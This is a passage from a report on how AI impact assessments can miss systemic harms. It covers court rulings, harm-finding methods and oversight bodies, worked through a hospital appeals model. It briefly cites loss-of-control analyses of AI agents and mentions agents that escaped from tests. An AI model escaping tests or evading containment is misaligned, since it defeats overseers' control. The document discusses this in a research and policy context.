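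Sotomayor's principle is more useful for AI than the majority's. Almost any effect of deploying AI depends on someone else's decision, so an assessor who could ignore separate projects could ignore nearly everything outside the organization using the AI. Under Sotomayor's principle, the hospitals would have to ask what they can control, which includes how many letters they send and how quickly they expand, but not an insurer's staffing. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) argues that the majority's limits on scope have no basis in the wording of NEPA or in the Court's earlier decisions.

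### The oil wells in Surrey

A year earlier, British judges decided a similar question the other way. As the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of R (on the application of Finch)* (2024) explains, a developer wanted to extract oil from six wells in Surrey, in southern England, over 20 years. The law required an assessment of the project's direct and indirect effects on the environment, including the climate. The developer counted the greenhouse gases that would escape from the site but not those from burning the oil.

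Surrey County Council at first advised the developer to consider how much the oil would warm the planet, according to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (on the application of Sarah Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). It later accepted the narrower assessment, so the public received no information about the emissions from burning the oil before the council granted permission.

The court held, by three votes to two, that the permission was unlawful. Both sides accepted that people would inevitably burn the oil and that experts could estimate the emissions by an established method. The majority saw no reason to exclude an effect that was certain and measurable just because it would happen elsewhere. A lower-court judge had worried that a steelworks would then have to assess the emissions of every car and aircraft made from its steel. The majority replied that the oil was known to be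 destined for burning, whereas steel has so many uses that an assessor might reasonably decide that no meaningful estimate is possible.

Lord Sales, dissenting, thought that the national government was already dealing with these emissions through its own policies, and that a local council should not base decisions on its own views about them. This is a serious argument for a narrow scope because another body would cover the excluded effect. The majority answered that national policy was relevant to whether the council should permit the wells, but did not excuse the council from finding out the consequences first.

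### Why the courts disagreed

In both countries, the law lets officials approve a harmful project as long as they have considered its significant effects. The American judges largely let the agency decide how far that duty extends. The British judges unanimously refused to let each council decide this for itself, because two councils could then give opposite answers about the same kind of oil well and both be right.

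The disagreement comes partly from the authorities' different powers. Surrey could consider the emissions when it decided whether to permit the wells, while the Board, on Sotomayor's reading, could not refuse a railway because of its cargo. Her reasoning is therefore compatible with the British decision. The American majority's reasoning is harder to reconcile with it, because Kavanaugh treated refineries as separate projects that break the causal chain, whereas the British majority held that refining oil does not break the chain between extracting it and burning it.

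The British distinction between oil and steel is also useful for assessing AI. A hospital's extra appeals are like the oil, because the hospital plans to send them and can estimate their number. The delay in the courts is more like the steel, because it depends on how insurers react, how many patients give up and what other hospitals do. A hospital could reasonably report the number of appeals and leave estimating the delay to someone with more information.

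Assessors can also overestimate a project's effects by counting everything that follows from it. The British judgment cites research finding that each barrel of oil left in the ground reduces world consumption by only 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run, since other producers partly make up the difference. The total emissions from burning a field's oil are therefore about 1.7 to 5 times the net increase the field causes. Similarly, if patients using their own chatbots would have filed 200 of the hospital's 500 extra appeals anyway, the hospital's model adds only 300.

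### Do broader assessments change decisions?

Two established types of assessment cover more than a single project. A cumulative effects assessment adds a project's effects to those of other projects in the same area or on the same resource. A strategic assessment examines a whole plan or programme, preferably before anyone applies to build its parts. For the Uinta Basin, a strategic assessment might have covered how much oil the region should produce and how to transport it, with the railway as only one option.

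Strategic assessment would probably suit the appeals model better. If ten hospitals each wrote their own cumulative assessment, each would have to ask the other nine for their plans, for a total of 90 requests, while a regulator could get the same information with ten. Each hospital would also find that the region's reviewers were going to be overloaded, but none could prevent it alone. A regulator could ask all ten to expand more slowly or ask the insurers to hire reviewers.

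American agencies are now freer to avoid cumulative assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* concludes that the railway decision and the Trump administration's rule changes give individual agencies more authority over these choices. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission said it would cut back cumulative reviews of new energy projects. *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews* (Anchondo and Farah, 2026) quotes its chair, Laura Swett, as saying that the law did not require the analysis and that it wasted staff's and applicants' time and money. At the same meeting the commission took several actions on connecting data centres to the electricity grid. A regulator can therefore still address a problem shared by many projects without repeating the analysis in every application, but only if it chooses to.

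Courts elsewhere have moved towards wider scopes, though for the effects of single projects rather than the total effect of many. On 13 November 2026 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the approvals of three offshore oil and gas fields were invalid because the government had not considered the emissions from burning their output. Two of the fields were already producing. But Drugmand (2026) reports in *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields* that the decision does not require any of the fields to shut down, and that the ministry will reassess the permits.

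Something similar happened to Jackdaw, a gas field in the British part of the North Sea. The government first approved it in June 2022, according to the Greenpeace campaigner Hamid (2026) in *Jackdaw and Rosebank*. A legal challenge over its environmental effects overturned the approval, but the government approved it again in October 2026, according to Law360's *Jackdaw Gas Field Gets Greenlight After Emissions Challenge* (2026). The new decision did deal with the emissions from burning the gas, which is one reason Hilson (2026), in *Waiting or Pushing?*, thinks lawyers should study it closely. In mid-November the government had not yet decided on Rosebank, a large oil field it had first approved in 2023.

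In these cases, a wider scope has so far had a clearer effect on what officials had to consider than on what they decided. These cases are a poor guide to how often broader assessments change decisions, because campaigners choose which approvals to challenge and a government may be reluctant to stop a field that is already producing. Counting refused permits would also miss any developers who redesigned or dropped a project because of what they expected an assessment to find.

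An Australian decision connects the wider scope more directly to action. On 7 October 2026 the country's High Court ruled by three votes to two that a planning authority in New South Wales must consider conditions to limit the emissions from burning a mine's coal. Those emissions made up 98% of the project's total. Hilson (2026) explains in *A New Frontier for Project-Based Climate Litigation* that the authority could not simply say it had considered the emissions, though much of the ruling depends on the wording of that state's law. The authority may still approve the mine once it has considered what it could do about the harm. Without a step like this, officials can describe a systemic effect in detail and still proceed as planned.

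### A test for narrow scopes

A narrow scope does little harm if the assessors state what they have excluded, another assessor covers it, and someone combines the results. The table applies these three conditions to the two court cases and to the appeals model.

| Condition | Utah railway | Surrey wells | Appeals model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors state the exclusion | Yes, with an estimate of emissions | The assessment covered only the site and gave no figure for burning the oil | No |
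| Another assessor covers it | Other agencies regulate wells and refineries | National government, according to Lord Sales | Nobody has agreed to |
| Someone combines the results | The majority opinion names nobody | National climate policy might do this | Nobody |

The first condition is the easiest to meet, because it would take a few sentences and no extra testing. The hospitals could write on the first page that they assessed only accuracy and privacy, and that each hospital expects to send 500 more appeals a month.

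Naming another organisation is not enough to meet the second condition, because that organisation may not examine the effect in question. An insurance regulator might check whether insurers refuse claims fairly without counting appeals, and a court might count its cases without recording where they come from. The hospitals would need to ask whether the regulator will examine the load on reviewers, and whether it has the data and powers to do so. If not, they should state that the effect remains uncovered.

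Even when other assessors cover every part of an effect, they can still miss the combined effect. Suppose 1,000 new wells in the Uinta Basin each produced an equal share of the emissions in the Board's upper estimate. Each well would add 0.0001% of the world's total, and each agency that approved one could reasonably call its effect on the climate negligible. Together, the wells would add about as much as Sweden emits.

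For the appeals model, a regulator could combine the results with simple arithmetic. It would need to know how many extra appeals each hospital expects, rather than the hospital's verdict on delay, and which company supplies the hospital's model.

If a regulator agreed to do this, the hospitals would be right to keep their narrow scope and spend their 400 hours on the letters. Currently, the appeals model fails all three conditions, and its good results on accuracy and privacy don't make up for that.

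The test is less useful for effects that nobody has thought of. The hospitals exclude every other effect, known or unknown, by saying that they assessed only accuracy and privacy. But they cannot ask a regulator to watch for a particular harm they have not imagined.

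## How can a panel find harms outside its brief?

Before the hospitals can ask a regulator to watch for a harm, somebody has to think of it. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of more than 300 AI auditing tools, which found far less work on discovering harms than on measuring technical performance. But panels can borrow methods from project management and safety engineering, where people have faced the same problem for longer.

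### Private lists before templates

Many panels start with a template, a form with headings and questions about possible harms. Johnson and Heidari (2023) studied how templates affect which issues people think of in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*. In an 80-minute class, 38 students worked in small teams on a form from the US government, the Canadian government or Microsoft. They imagined assessing a realistic video chatbot, either for general use or for job interviews. Before and after filling in the form, each student privately listed the three issues that seemed most important.

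The forms broadened the students' thinking. After using them, several students named effects on people who would never use the product, such as job losses, which nobody had listed before. But the form each student used also influenced what they added. Five students who had used Microsoft's form added stereotyping, and nobody else did. Only the US form had a question about children, and several students who had used it began to worry about them.

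The study was small, and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. Still, it gives a panel good reason to collect members' private lists of harms before handing out templates. It also suggests giving members different templates, because people with the same template tend to add the same harms.

Writing alone also avoids two problems of group discussion: people have to wait for others to finish speaking, and they may keep an odd idea to themselves for fear of being judged (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026, *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*). In a 1991 analysis of many experiments, cited in *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), groups came up with fewer unique ideas than people working alone.

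Panel members might need 20 minutes to list harms privately. They still need to meet afterwards, because one member may see what another's note implies. For example, a nurse might write only "more letters", and a former insurance clerk would know who has to read them.

### Imagining that the deployment has failed

In a premortem, the leader tells a team to imagine that its project has already failed badly. Members write down possible reasons on their own, then take turns reading one out until the group has recorded them all. The project manager uses the list to improve the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique in 2007, but *The premortem*, by Collins, calls the academic literature on it thin.

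Supporters usually quote a figure from a 1989 experiment, in which people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good. Collins points out that Klein nevertheless described the result as a greater ability to identify reasons "correctly".

Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* describes a more useful test, in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to give a torpedo a fuse that would go off near its target instead of on contact. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method a team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible.

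Gallop took the torpedo plan from a real project, so the academics could also check the lists against serious problems that the project had not foreseen. The premortem teams found more of those too. This is unusually direct evidence that a method finds real risks, but it comes from a single case.

Premortems also make people less confident. In a 2010 experiment, 178 students judged a plan for a lockdown during a flu pandemic, and a premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor and colleagues found that imagining failure lowered students' confidence in a cybersecurity plan, while imagining success made no clear difference. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident, and neither experiment could show that they were.

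The wording of the prompt probably matters a lot for systemic effects. If the hospitals imagine that the appeals model "failed", they will think of wrong letters and leaked records, not of the backlog, which happens because the model succeeds. The leader could instead say that a year has passed, the letters are excellent, and a newspaper has reported that the model seriously harmed people who never used it. None of these experiments used a prompt like that, so its advantage is only a guess.

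### Tracing unsafe interactions

Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a much slower method. Safety engineers developed it for accidents that can happen even when every part of a system works as designed. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe its four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could cause them, and draw a boundary around the system.
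2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take it, take it in the wrong circumstances, take it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out what could lead to each unsafe action.

In the appeals example, one control action is "the hospital sends an appeal", which is unsafe if the reviewers are already at their limit. The analysts would then ask why a hospital would send the appeal anyway, and the diagram would show that nobody tells the hospitals how long the queue is. The analysts would have found both the harm and a simple precaution, since the insurers could publish the length of the queue every week.

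*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods, fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), on the same three systems. In FMEA, analysts ask how each component of a system could fail. Twenty-one students worked in three groups on the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. Every group used all three methods, each on a different system, and wrote safety requirements for the software.

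| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA's lead is partly due to the extra time. Per hour of work, it produced about 23% of all the requirements, compared with 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees. The first column adds up to 100%, so it must count some requirements more than once unless no two methods led to the same one. It therefore shows how much each method produced, not how much of the real danger the method found. There were only nine group sessions, one for each combination of method and system.

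Researchers have since adapted STPA to AI. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a version extended for machine learning found hazards that the standard version missed, but it was more complicated and took longer. Rismani and colleagues analysed an alert for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and image generators. They found that the sepsis alert could pass an accuracy audit and still contribute to a death if a clinician misread it or trusted it too much. For the insulin pump alone, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months.

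The best evidence that STPA finds real problems is a pilot at Google, described in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025). Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service and found several defects. Correcting these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents that did occur, though that is a judgement made in hindsight.

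However, the boundary drawn in the first step also limits the scope of the analysis. Rismani and colleagues give the example of roofers, who can put safety fences on the roof they are repairing but not on the neighbour's. If the hospitals draw the boundary around what they control, the diagram will omit the reviewers and the analysis will miss the backlog.

Recent work on advanced AI has this limit. Mylius analysed AI agents that work inside an AI company, as did Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, and both analyses drew the boundary around the company. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left out harms to society because they thought including them would make the analysis too diffuse. They also expect different analysts to find different hazards in the same material. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several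 analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists of hazards.

Language models could reduce the cost of STPA by doing part of the work, but they also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to one such tool and found several, such as someone emailing a report before anyone has resolved its errors.

### Lay people, affected groups and crowds

A panel can also ask people outside it to write scenarios. It might give a court clerk one page about the appeals model and ask the clerk to describe an ordinary workday two years after launch. The panel would then look for possible harms in the scenario.

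Govers and colleagues adapted two related methods for AI. In empathy mapping, a team chooses someone the system affects and writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. Each team picked one person they could relate to and one they could not. In a futures wheel, a team assumes that a use of AI has become mainstream and asks what happens next. It then asks what follows from each answer, and continues for three rounds.

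The futures wheel suits joint effects particularly well because the team starts by assuming wide use, so it doesn't have to notice that use for itself. But in this version of the method, the team adds a consequence only if everyone finds it plausible, so one doubtful surgeon could veto a court clerk's warning. A panel that wants to find unfamiliar harms should keep the disputed consequence and record the disagreement.

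There is little direct evidence on which harms lay people find when they write scenarios. The closest is *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 960 American adults. Each participant read a short scenario in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Eight experts had checked the 24 scenarios, which covered 12 kinds of failure. Participants generally knew about failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that begin with a developer's decisions, such as how to collect data.

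The researchers left out one kind of failure, the heavy use of resources, because it does not usually show up when one person uses a chatbot. Scenario writers may well miss joint effects for the same reason. A patient can describe a long wait but cannot know that ten hospitals caused it. The panel can still use the wait as a clue if it takes it to someone who can see the whole queue.

Experts' concerns vary too. When Saeri and colleagues asked their AI experts for the three risks that worried them most, only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. If three people were drawn at random from a large group like this, there would be a 39% chance that none of them had picked it. With ten people, the chance would be about 4%. What a small panel discusses can therefore depend on who happens to be on it.

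Making a panel more varied helps more than making it larger. Suppose an AI specialist has a 5% chance of thinking of the backlog, and somebody who has processed appeals has a 50% chance. The chance that at least one panel member thinks of it is then 87% with 40 specialists and 94% with four people who have processed appeals. These figures assume that everyone thinks independently. Specialists who read the same papers probably don't, so the chance for the 40 would be lower than 87%.

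Outsiders can also exaggerate. Saeri and colleagues' experts ranked overreliance on AI eighth among their top concerns, but those who rated its severity placed it twentieth. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may seem more prominent than they should. None of these studies compared the harms that a crowd, a group of experts and the people affected would each list for the same deployment, though that experiment would be straightforward to run.

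### Language models that propose harms

The first tools of this kind relied on the much weaker models of 2023 and 2024. *RiskLens* (2026), which describes a newer tool that draws on past incidents, summarises four of the early ones. AHA! generated examples of harm to different groups of people. ExploreGen suggested possible uses of a technology and sorted them by the AI Act's risk levels. BLIP collected unwanted consequences of digital technology from online articles, and Farsight showed developers reports of incidents involving systems similar to the ones they were building.

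Govers and colleagues reviewed eight tools and found that all of them helped one person at a time. They therefore tested AI help for whole teams in ten workshops with 54 participants, comparing teams that had it with teams that did not. When the teams assessed a chatbot companion, those with AI produced better assessments and had a higher opinion of the session. When they assessed a system for allocating donor kidneys, AI improved the assessments very little. Govers and colleagues suspect that current AI is less useful where deep expertise matters. The appeals model may be more like the kidney system, because listing its harms well requires knowing how insurers and courts work.

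The teams also used AI less when thinking of harms than when sorting and refining them. Govers and colleagues recommend that AI offer only hints in the early stage, and only when a team gets stuck. This fits well with private listing, since people who see a model's list first may stop looking for other harms.

Researchers have also had models brainstorm risks with each other. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) evaluates a group of AI agents against 244 distinct risks of chatbot companions that people had listed in eight workshops. The list is a useful benchmark, but it cannot confirm harms the participants missed. All the participants used chatbot companions, so the list may include too few harms to people who don't.

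Asking several language models about possible harms may add less variety than a panel expects. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. The middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts give. Models that agree on one probability might still list different harms. But language models make many of the same errors on tests, so a panel should not treat five models as five separate members.

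A model can write a list of harms in a minute, so most of the time goes into checking it. If the list has 200 harms and the panel spends five minutes on each, the checking takes almost 17 hours, which puts the panel in much the same position as the insurers' reviewers.

### Reserving a probability for unlisted harms

However a panel makes its list of harms, it can reserve an explicit probability for "any other serious harm". This takes a minute and records that the list is incomplete. Choosing the number is hard because people tend to give a catch-all category too little probability.

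Testers can estimate part of that number from data. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, build on a 1953 method for estimating how likely the next animal a naturalist sees is to belong to a new species. The classic estimate is

kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations

Suppose the hospitals check 400 letters and find eight kinds of error, four of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next letter contains a new kind of error is 4/400, or 1%. The estimate uses the kinds seen only once because, if there are many of them, there are probably more rare kinds still to find. At that rate, a hospital that sends 600 letters a month could expect up to about six with unfamiliar errors in the first month.

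If a tester recalculates the estimate after every letter and stops as soon as it looks good, a lucky run could end the testing too early. Li and colleagues' method gives an upper limit that stays valid however often the tester checks. On records of real coding agents, it gave tighter limits than a simple correction of the classic estimate.

The method requires test cases that resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and someone who can recognise a failure from the system's output. It therefore suits errors in letters but not the backlog, so the panel still has to rely on judgement for systemic effects.

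### The panel's two figures

Suppose the hospitals' panel consists of doctors, engineers and a privacy officer. They rate errors and leaks, then give 5% to "any other serious harm" in the first year. Next, they invite an insurer's reviewer, a court clerk, a patients' advocate and a nurse from a hospital that does not use the model. The four outsiders list harms that the panel had not considered, and the panel rates each one:

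- urgent appeals wait weeks longer for a decision (5%)
- insurers refuse more claims to offset their costs (3%)
- court hearings for other patients slip by months (2%)
- overloaded reviewers skim the appeals that patients write themselves (2%).

The four ratings add up to 12%, although the panel had just given 5% to everything missing from its list. The chance of at least one of these harms is 12% if no two can happen in the same year, and 11.5% if they are independent. In either case, the panel has contradicted itself. But if the last three happen only when the first one does, the chance is 5%. The two answers are then compatible, but only if there is no chance of a harm that the outsiders also missed.

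The 5% is probably too low, because the panel had no specific harms in mind when it rated the category, as with the pruned fault trees. The 12% may well be too high, because separate ratings tend to add up to too much and these four harms overlap. The outsiders may also have mentioned the harms they personally dread. But even 12% could be too low, because it leaves out any harm that nobody in the room has thought of.

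Some of the increase may come from learning. If the clerk explained that the courts were already months behind, the panel was right to raise its estimate. To separate learning from the effect of unpacking, the panel could split in two after hearing the outsiders. One half would rate the four harms separately, and the other would give a single figure for "any of these four". If their answers were 12% and 7%, the 5-point gap would probably come mostly from splitting the question. With only a few people in each half, the gap could also be due to chance, so the comparison would be more informative over many sessions.

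Averaging the two figures to 8.5% would hide the disagreement without correcting either error. The panel should keep both figures and a record of how it reached them.

| | First figure | Second figure |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Any serious harm not on the hospitals' list | Four named harms, rated separately |
| Answer | 5% | 5% + 3% + 2% + 2% = 12% |
| When the panel answered | Before hearing the outsiders | After hearing them |
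| Likely error | Too low, because little came to mind | Too high, because of separate ratings and overlap |
| Check after a year | Did any serious unlisted harm occur? | Which of the four occurred? |

The panel should then ask again for an estimate of the chance of any harm that is on neither list. Otherwise, the four new entries could make the list seem complete.

Some decisions are the same under either figure. Suppose a serious unlisted harm would cost $2 million and a slower launch would prevent it. The expected loss is $100,000 at a 5% probability and $240,000 at 12%, so a delay that costs $50,000 is worthwhile either way. A delay that costs $150,000 is worthwhile at 12% but not at 5%, so the panel should look for better information before deciding. It could start by asking the insurers how many appeals their reviewers can handle.

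### Checking the figures against later incidents

The panel has to define each harm before the launch so that someone can check the figures later. "Urgent appeals wait weeks longer" could become "the average wait for an urgent appeal rises by at least 14 days within a year". The panel should also record who will look up the result, such as the insurer's reviewer. For the catch-all category, the panel could ask the same outsiders again after six and twelve months what has gone wrong, since the hospitals might never hear about it otherwise.

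If waiting times rise, the cause might be an insurer's staff cuts rather than the model. The record should therefore have separate entries for whether the harm occurred and whether the model contributed to it.

One year's result is very weak evidence about which figure was better, because the harm would be possible but unlikely at either 5% or 12%. Even with 100 similar and independent assessments, where 5% would imply about five harms and 12% about twelve, the count would point to the wrong figure roughly one time in ten. Ten hospitals that share one backlog would not provide ten independent results. A useful record would therefore have to combine results from many independent deployments.

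A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. If the hospitals slow their launch because the reviewer warned them, and no backlog appears, anyone simply counting correct warnings will mark this one wrong. The panel should record what it did about each harm it warned of, and the people who check the warnings should count the harms it acted on separately from those it ignored.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether the harms these methods add to a list turn out to be real. Researchers have mostly counted ideas or asked judges to rate their plausibility and originality. Gallop's torpedo experiment and Google's pilot compared results with real events, but neither assessed AI's effects on society. Even if 19 of the 20 harms a panel adds never happen, the remaining one may be important enough to justify the panel's time.

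Researchers could test these methods without waiting years for new incidents. People assessing GPT-4 today already know what has happened since its release, so researchers could instead use a language model whose training data ended before then. They could give it the original description of GPT-4, ask it to list possible harms using each method, and count how many later occurred. The results would apply more to old language models than to human panels, but they would show whether the methods that produce longer lists also identify more harms that later occur.

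## Who should answer for harms that no assessment covers?

The hospitals' panel can now predict that urgent appeals will wait weeks longer, but it cannot hire reviewers for an insurer or make nine other hospitals slow down. The prediction is useful only if somebody has a duty to look into the harm, can get the information they need and has the power to act. Many bodies have the duty but little of the information or power. In the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, governments gave almost none of the bodies they set up to evaluate AI the power to act on their findings.

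### The rule for research ethics boards

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. Under the US health department's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the board compares the risks to the people in the study with the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge it may produce. But the board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained", such as effects on public policy, among the risks.

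The comparison of benefits and harms is therefore lopsided. For example, a board that reviews a study of stress sensors at work may count the value of knowing how to measure stress, but not the harm if employers later use the sensors to monitor millions of workers.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. IRBs are powerful because university officials cannot approve a study that the board has refused. If boards could consider effects on public policy, they might block research because they disliked its political implications. However, the rule does not assign anyone else to consider these effects.

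One option is to widen the boards' scope a little. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that IRBs also try to reduce the risks to living people whom a study exposes to harm without enrolling them. This would help a bystander, but probably not the workers in the example, whose employers would harm them long after the study ended.

### Stanford's second review

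Stanford University instead set up a separate review for what the boards leave out. *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, traces the idea to an email about a rejected grant, in which the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that IRBs dealt with risks to human subjects rather than to human society. The computer scientist Michael Bernstein, who had worked on the application, helped turn the remark into the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which began in 2020.

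*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) works at Stanford. Researchers who apply to the university's AI institute for a grant also write a statement, usually about a page long, on the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They have to say what they will do about these risks and consider what would happen if a company they don't control copied their work. The institute judges the applications on merit and sends the ESR the ones it wants to fund. At least two academics read each of these, one from roughly the same field and one from another. These reviewers either pass the proposal or ask the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once.

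The institute does not release the money until the review is complete, so even researchers with no interest in ethics must take part. But the ESR can only recommend that the institute refuse a grant, and a researcher who dislikes the process can look for money elsewhere.

In its first year, the ESR reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten small ones, and eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the 35 small grants, the panel raised at least one issue that the researchers had not mentioned. This is fairly direct evidence that readers given a different task notice different things, although any second group of readers might have found something new.

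The effect on the research itself is less certain. In a survey, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their project. When interviewers asked 16 researchers for details, four could name a concrete change, and six more expected the review to shape their early-stage projects. One team considered making privacy its main research question. The people who designed the ESR also ran the study, and they had no comparison group and no record of what the researchers thought beforehand.

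By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million in research funds, according to a letter from the AI institute Stanford HAI and scholars who work on the review (Stanford HAI, 2024). The most common risks in the institute's projects were bias (80%), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%).

Some of the harms the reviewers considered were cross-sector effects. When one team proposed an AI tool to diagnose cancer, the reviewers noted that insurers might use it to refuse coverage. For a proposal to build AI tutors, they asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and the researchers promised to design the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room.

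Still, the panel raised harms to society in general for only five of the 35 small grants. Researchers found it hard to think beyond the scope of an IRB, and 14 of their 35 statements discussed IRB matters such as participant safety. The ESR also reviews proposals one at a time, so it could approve ten similar tools without anyone considering their combined effect.

A medical researcher told the interviewers that an IRB would be "in real trouble" if it passed too many harmful experiments, but that the ESR would face no such consequences. The ESR's job is to look for long-range harms, but nobody at Stanford has to answer for those harms once a company has adopted the research.

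### An owner for each exclusion

It would take less work to publish a scope statement that names an owner for every excluded effect. The statement would also record whether each owner has agreed to the role, what information the assessors will send them and when somebody will check the result.

The hospitals might name their state's insurance regulator as the owner of delays at insurers, and the state's court administrators as the owners of delays in court. The statement should have a column for whether each owner has accepted the role, because otherwise assessors could avoid responsibility for any awkward harm by naming somebody else. It should also record refusals, so that legislators can see which harms have no owner.

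An owner who agrees to answer for a harm may still be unable to do much about it. In the United States, an insurance regulator can demand figures from insurers but usually has no authority over a hospital's software. The UK's lead department for pandemics had a similar problem before Covid-19. A scope statement can show the gaps in responsibility, but a government has to give someone new powers to close them.

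### Councils of regulators

Regulators could share responsibility for a harm that falls under several of their jurisdictions. The United States took this approach in finance in 2010, when Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury secretary chairs the council, and its ten voting members include the heads of the main federal financial regulators. Its job is to look for threats to the whole financial system, a responsibility that no single regulator had before 2008.

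The council's strongest power is to place a large financial company that isn't a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In 2013 and 2014 it did this to AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge cancelled the decision, partly because the council had not considered what it would cost the company. The council released GE Capital that year, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no companies under this supervision.

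GE Capital's release was arguably a success, since the company had sold most of its lending business and become much less dangerous. Prudential and MetLife are harder to judge, because the council's insurance expert, the member who knew the industry best, had voted against including the two insurers.

The council can also recommend stricter rules to a regulator, which must then adopt them or explain why not. In 2012 it proposed to do this for money market funds. Investors treat these funds almost like bank accounts, and had fled them in 2008. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the funds, had been unable to agree on a reform, but it adopted one in 2014. The council's pressure may have helped to break the deadlock, but the resulting rule was not a good one. Part of it probably gave investors a reason to get out early when they fled some of the funds again in March 2020,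 and the commission later removed that part.

A similar council for AI could bring together officials who each see part of the backlog, such as those responsible for hospitals, insurers and courts. Together they would probably notice the backlog sooner than any of them would alone. Whether they acted would depend on each member's powers and on whether they put a shared problem ahead of their own agencies' work.

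### Investigation boards

An investigation board takes responsibility for investigating harm after it has happened. The best-known model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It can demand documents and testimony, but it cannot fine anyone or write rules. Litigants cannot use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

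The transport board cannot make rules, and this has sometimes caused very long delays. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board urged the government to consider automatic controls that could stop a train before a crash. Congress did not require such controls until 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

A board also needs protection from the government that created it. In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry but no power to demand evidence. In 2024 the board published a harsh report on Microsoft's security after Chinese hackers read American officials' email. The department dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of telephone companies.

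Investigators would have plenty of AI cases, since a database cited by Schwab and colleagues recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. A board would suit cases like the agents that escaped from tests, because there is a definite event and someone has the logs. The backlog has no such event, because each appeal is legitimate and the wait grows by a few days a month. A board could cover harms like this only if its mandate included a measurable trigger, such as a specified rise in average waits.

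### An office that adds up the assessments

A permanent office could collect figures from many assessments and look for combined effects before anyone reports an incident. The law that created the financial council also created such an office, the Office of Financial Research, which can require financial companies to hand over data.

Even with legal authority, the office was slow to fill gaps in its data. Repo lending, in which firms borrow cash overnight against securities, was central to the 2008 crisis. In May 2024, almost 14 years after Congress created it, the office adopted a rule to collect daily data on one large, poorly monitored part of this market. An office for AI would also have to decide what data to request, since hospitals, insurers and software companies have no common way to report how they use a model.

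The table applies these arrangements to the appeals model.

| Arrangement | Who would own the backlog | Could the owner get the figures? | Could the owner slow the appeals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review like Stanford's | The funder, while the model is still a research project | Only what the researchers provide | Only by withholding the grant |
| Scope statement | Whoever agrees to | Only what the hospitals offer | Only with powers the owner already has |
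| Council of regulators | Its members jointly | Yes, if members share their data | Only through a member |
| Investigation board | The board, after the harm | Yes, if it can demand evidence | No |
| Combining office | The office | Yes, if the law requires hospitals to report | No |

The most promising combination is probably an office that can demand the figures and a regulator that must respond to the office's findings, since neither would be enough alone.

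### The American plans of late 2026

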